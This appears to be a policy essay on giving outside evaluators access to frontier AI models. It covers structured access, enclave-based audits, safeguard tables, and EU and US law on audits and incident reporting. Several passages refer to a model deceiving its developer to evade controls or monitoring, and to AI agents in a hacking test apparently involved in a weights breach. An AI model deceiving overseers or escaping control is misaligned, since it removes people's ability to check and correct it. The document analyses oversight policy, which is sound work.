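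These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kapoor and colleagues mainly assessed the evidence on existing models, while Seger and colleagues worried about future ones. If the added risk is uncertain and a release is permanent, a developer has a good reason to test a model before releasing it. But this justifies delay only if somebody runs the tests, and researchers lose the scientific benefits of open weights in the meantime.

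The Next Web's 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November.

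Filtering out the material is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because the downloader has to teach the model what it lacks rather than just remove a safeguard. But fine-tuning on hacking material could probably restore some of the lost skill. The filter also makes the model less useful to people who defend networks. Seger and colleagues' concern looks stronger than it did in 2023, because Moonshot can't withdraw the model, which kept most of its skill.

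Kapoor and colleagues, however, would calculate the added risk by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with everything else an attacker could use in November 2026, rather than with its predecessor. Small public models had already recognised some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, at least when testers pointed them to the right code. Closed models were stronger still, but their developers can block accounts. The added risk from an open model is probably greatest when it first overtakes other tools that lack such controls, and then shrinks as others catch up. Test scores alone can't measure this risk, because real attackers also need targets, time and a way to avoid being caught.

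### Access without a copy

Developers have several ways to let outsiders study a model that give more access than a public chatbot but less than a download. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) uses that term for arrangements in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. An ordinary API is one example, but the interface can also give researchers information about the model's internals.

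In a *secure room*, evaluators work on the developer's premises or equipment and take out only what the developer approves. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked in roughly this way at OpenAI's offices. A secure room protects the weights well, but few people can take part, and the developer may see what the evaluators are looking for.

With *remote queries on internals*, evaluators send a request, such as for one layer's activations while the model reads a question, and the developer's computers run it and return the result. Deciding how much to return is difficult. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which passes on 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the output of all the layers comes to about 4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token transcript. About 200 such transcripts would take up as much space as the weights. Nobody could read the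 weights directly from this data, but it would reveal the model's dimensions and might help a rival imitate it.

The developer could return only a calculated result, such as a lie detector's score for each answer, instead of the model's activations. This reveals far less, but the evaluator can't search the activations for problems she didn't expect. She also has to trust that the developer ran the right model and did not keep her questions.

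### Confidential computing

Confidential computing reduces the need for this trust. It runs the model in an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that the computer's owner can't normally read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key.
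2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the chip signs it. This signed report is known as an attestation.
3. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of software it has inspected, and sends its secrets only if they match.
4. The enclave runs the agreed calculation, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The parties still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the computer won't work together against them. FlashProve's mathematical proofs avoid that problem but need far more computing power than an enclave, whose overhead Trask and colleagues put below 5%.

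*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to examine a model's internals inside an enclave. In outline, a test would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on who runs the machines. The paper describes three arrangements that distribute trust differently.
2. Both check the attestation. The developer then loads the weights into the enclave, and the evaluator loads her tests.
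3. The evaluator requests measurements through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface". It provides signals for analysis, but not the weights.
4. The results pass through a controlled exit, which limits how much information can leave.
5. The evaluator receives the permitted measurements, and the weights stay inside.

Confidential computing hardware is ready for production, according to the paper, but the measuring interface is a design that still needs to be built and tested. A closely related design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has gone further. It would let an evaluator record activations, change them, and trace which inputs most affect the output. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, report a trial of this kind of access on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters.

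The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time in that trial, because the measuring tool keeps passing instructions between the main processor and the GPU, and encryption slows that traffic. The total slowdown from measurement was larger. In the detailed timings for one configuration, ordinary use took 0.445 seconds, while use with both the tool and the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long, which is probably acceptable for an audit. Most of this slowdown came from running the model in the step-by-step mode that the tool requires with or without an enclave.

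The table compares the main trials.

| Trial | Model | Was anything secret? | What the evaluator could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | No: public model and public biology questions | Test results |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 | No: published weights | Test results that users can verify |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | No: published weights | Measurements of the model's internals |
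| Google and outside evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes: private weights and private questions | The model's replies |

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the first trial, whose evaluation took under two hours, as a rehearsal. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a public registry that lets users check whether they are talking to the model that passed the audit. A deep audit of a closed model needs access to internals while the weights stay secret, and none of the four trials combined the two.

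In the Google pilot, the evaluators AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini with private questions about subjects such as weapons and hate speech. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the method to an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. Google was less able to read the questions than it would have been with an ordinary API, but the evaluators still had to trust it a good deal, because Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and nobody outside Google could inspect it. AVERI knew about this weakness and accepted it. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and say that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

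Enclaves also have limits that better audit software can't remove. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but are not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that recent products have given up resistance to physical attacks for speed. The main threat is therefore whoever runs the machines. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer runs them, and the model's weights are at risk if the evaluator does. A neutral host that both sides trust would suit them better.

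*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use. The gap is partly technical because the measuring interfaces are immature. But a secure room needs no new technology, so developers could give more people access through one now.

### Matching safeguards to access

In the RUSI framework, Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access as a low, medium or high risk for eight kinds of harm, which is more practical than a general choice between openness and security. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. They list safeguards separately, by type of harm. The table combines the ratings and safeguards for every type of access with at least one high rating.

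| What the evaluator can reach | High risks | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Jailbreaks | Time limits on attack testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Internals, read only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Enclaves; no export of weights; session logs; staff screening |
| Internals, with permission to change them | Tampering; jailbreaks; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the project | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting; credentials that expire automatically |
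| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Access only to the parts needed; tools that detect data leaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage; a duty to report leaks |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that outlasts the project | Automatic expiry; regular checks for unused accounts |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the project | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; monitoring |

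The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of the safeguards are ordinary security practice, so they cost less than enclaves. For example, a developer worried that an evaluator might keep a password too long could set it to expire instead of refusing all access.

The report describes permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, but the list of safeguards includes none against tampering. Developers could remove most of that risk by hosting a separate copy of the model for the evaluator on their own servers and deleting it afterwards, so that the evaluator's changes never reach customers.

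The report also calls for a shared vocabulary and borrows the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but it moves raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. "AL1 access" in a contract could therefore include raw reasoning or exclude it, depending on which version the contract uses.

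## What access does the law require?

A developer that turns an evaluator away usually breaks no law. Of the European and American rules written for advanced AI models, only the EU's AI Act currently lets an outsider demand access to a model, and that outsider is a regulator. Some of the other measures require companies to publish documents and report accidents, and the rest rely on companies' promises. The table also includes the EU's Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, because it gives researchers a legal way to get data from platforms, and the AI laws give them no similar access.

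| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who gives access | Who gets it, and to what | When | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | The regulator or its experts: the model, including source code | On request | Nothing automatically |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that signed it | Outside evaluators: the model, raw reasoning, a version with few safeguards | Before and after release | Some company summaries; evaluators' findings |
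| EU Digital Services Act | In force | The largest platforms and search engines | Researchers approved by a regulator: platform data | After approval | The researchers' results |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | The state gets reports, not access | Within 15 days of an incident; risk summaries every three months | Safety frameworks and release reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, starts 1 January 2027 | Nobody | The state gets reports, not access | Within 72 hours of an incident | Safety frameworks and release reports |
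| US executive order | Binds agencies only | Companies that volunteer | Federal reviewers: unreleased models | Up to 30 days before release | No publication of results required |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large developers | Auditors they hire: records, staff and systems | Yearly, or at least every six months | Redacted audit reports |

### Europe

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under Article 92, the office normally starts by asking a company for documents. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, the Commission can request access to the model itself, through an API or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to test the model.

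Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. The article doesn't mention weights or activations. Its phrase "other technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, but a company could contest that.

The office doesn't have to publish what it finds, and it must protect trade secrets. The Act also doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype, so the office probably couldn't have demanded access to it.

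The Act requires companies to test their most powerful models but lets them do it themselves. Companies can help show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which does call for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

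The second exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but the company judges who is qualified. The Code's term "appropriate" access gives the company further discretion. Charnock and colleagues tried to turn that term into levels of access.

The Code's terms for after release are more specific. Unless the first exception applies, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its raw reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These promises are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators the company has accepted.

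Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide whether researchers get data from a platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create a serious security problem or expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make the change.

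This route covers research into risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and gives researchers access to a platform's data but not to a model's weights. It applies only to services that the Commission has designated, including chatbots built into them. On that basis, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Without a designation, researchers have no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40.

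### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may reveal more internal information than the published frameworks do.

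Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition, which has four parts:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
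- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, and no known damage came near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The last is harder to rule out. The agents were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether they would deceive the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. Even then, the breach would qualify only if it involved deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that decides this for itself has an obvious incentive to conclude that it doesn't need to report.

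New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state gives outside evaluators a right to test AI systems.

### Washington's voluntary reviews

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), leaves the review of unreleased models voluntary. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't create a new duty for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. This order is firmer about the government's own computers. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), it tells the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives on protecting federal systems. It also sets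 up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which companies may join.

A company can therefore decline a review without violating the order, but it may feel pressure to take part, because the government got both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models that same month.

The public also can't easily tell what companies are volunteering for. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Publishing the procedure would let outsiders compare the reviews with the Code of Practice and see whether the government treated companies alike, without requiring it to reveal any flaw it had found.

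The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, is also voluntary, so outside auditors or evaluators cannot enforce its promise to work with them. The administration has not explained how it will monitor what companies do under the September safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Much of the federal government's ability to test models depends on a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously called CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber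 director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Neither report gives an example of this. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, which led Congress to ask questions in August, so outsiders would have trouble noticing such changes. An informal arrangement makes them even harder to notice because nobody can look up who is allowed to change a report.

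Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. More money would let the centre test more, but it wouldn't protect the results from interference. The centre would also need a duty to publish and a director whom the White House couldn't easily remove.

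### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for mandatory access is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026 and had taken no further action by September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

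The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increase with a developer's size. Every developer of a model above 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report when releasing it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The two higher tiers would also need auditors:

- A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. It would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.
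- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. It would also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

The difference matters because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The second task is much harder, though, because the bill counts safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can measure how often a filter fails, but weighing medical advances against a small chance of mass death is as much a political judgment as a technical one.

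Both auditors would get the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work, which would give them strong outside-the-box access. The bill doesn't mention activations, fine-tuning or a minimum testing period, so auditors and developers would have to agree on how deeply to examine the model. A developer could make the yearly auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would make it much harder to review evidence as bulky as the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. Restrictions on a licensed auditor would have to be narrower, and the auditor would have to describe any important ones in its report.

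The licensed auditor would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. The audits would cover models that a company uses only internally, which testing at release misses. But the bill doesn't require an audit before each release, and Anthropic launched two models within three weeks in September 2026. If the auditor determined that a model had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a new report, and customers might already be using the model by then.

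Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact trade secrets and some other material, but would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much of the licensed auditor's report, the Commerce Department could review the redaction. The public would probably still not see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on its research, but the government could read an unredacted report and the material behind it.

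The department could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, though the bill doesn't require that a different auditor do it. No other measure in the table provides for reproducing an audit.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents closely resembles California's, but it includes a developer's loss of control of a model even if no one is killed or injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. The reports would be confidential.

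Several weaknesses could limit the bill's effect. The department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of the official who would license auditors and write most of the rules. The bill gives that official 180 days to issue the main regulations, which looks optimistic given how thinly the government has staffed CAISSI.

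The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this provision targets. Nat Purser of the auditing organisation AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and welcomed that its limits on states are narrower than those in an earlier draft. AVERI would benefit from a law that requires audits, but the bill offers far deeper access than the state laws it would displace. However, if the federal audit requirement turned out to be weak, a state couldn't later add a stronger one.

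### Who should get access, and who should pay?

These measures reflect a disagreement about whom to trust. One option is the government. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A government can compel access, handle military secrets and block a release. It also has its own political interests and may not publish the results. A law that gave CAISI full access to every model would add little to public knowledge if the centre still published nothing.

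Licensed auditors could provide more staff because developers would pay for them, but developers would also choose them. The FRONTIER Act bars payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit and requires licensed auditors to show independence from the industry. Even so, very few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so an auditor that lost one such client might lose much of its income. That risk could put pressure on an auditor even if its contract doesn't tie payment to the result.

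Under the bill, an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives auditors a reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. The bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

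An experiment in another industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally the factories chose and paid their auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

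The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI company's safety. Still, the experiment is better evidence than either side usually offers, and it supports paying auditors in a way that doesn't depend on clients choosing them. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to run its registration system, and Congress could use a similar fee to pay auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms have the skills and a developer may reasonably object to an auditor that also works for a rival. If officials picked the auditor instead, audits would raise the same worries about political influence as CAISSI does.

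Some developers want stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is about 43 to 64 working days, at least twice the 20 in the Code of Practice, so evaluators could do far more than they can now if they had access throughout the wait.

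David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for instance through rules that only established companies can afford. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, since it can pay for audits and already has evaluators inside. But that doesn't make outside testing a bad idea, and lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does for audits. The danger of capture is greater if the companies also choose their auditors and decide what the public may read.

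Independent researchers are the least likely to depend on the companies or the government, and there are many more of them. They can investigate questions that no official or paying client thought to ask. They are also the hardest group for developers to vet, which is a good reason not to give all of them versions without safeguards. The Digital Services Act deals with this by having a regulator check each applicant and the security of each project. A similar rule for AI could let the pharmacist study anonymised chatbot conversations to learn how patients phrase their questions. None of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act would give her that right.
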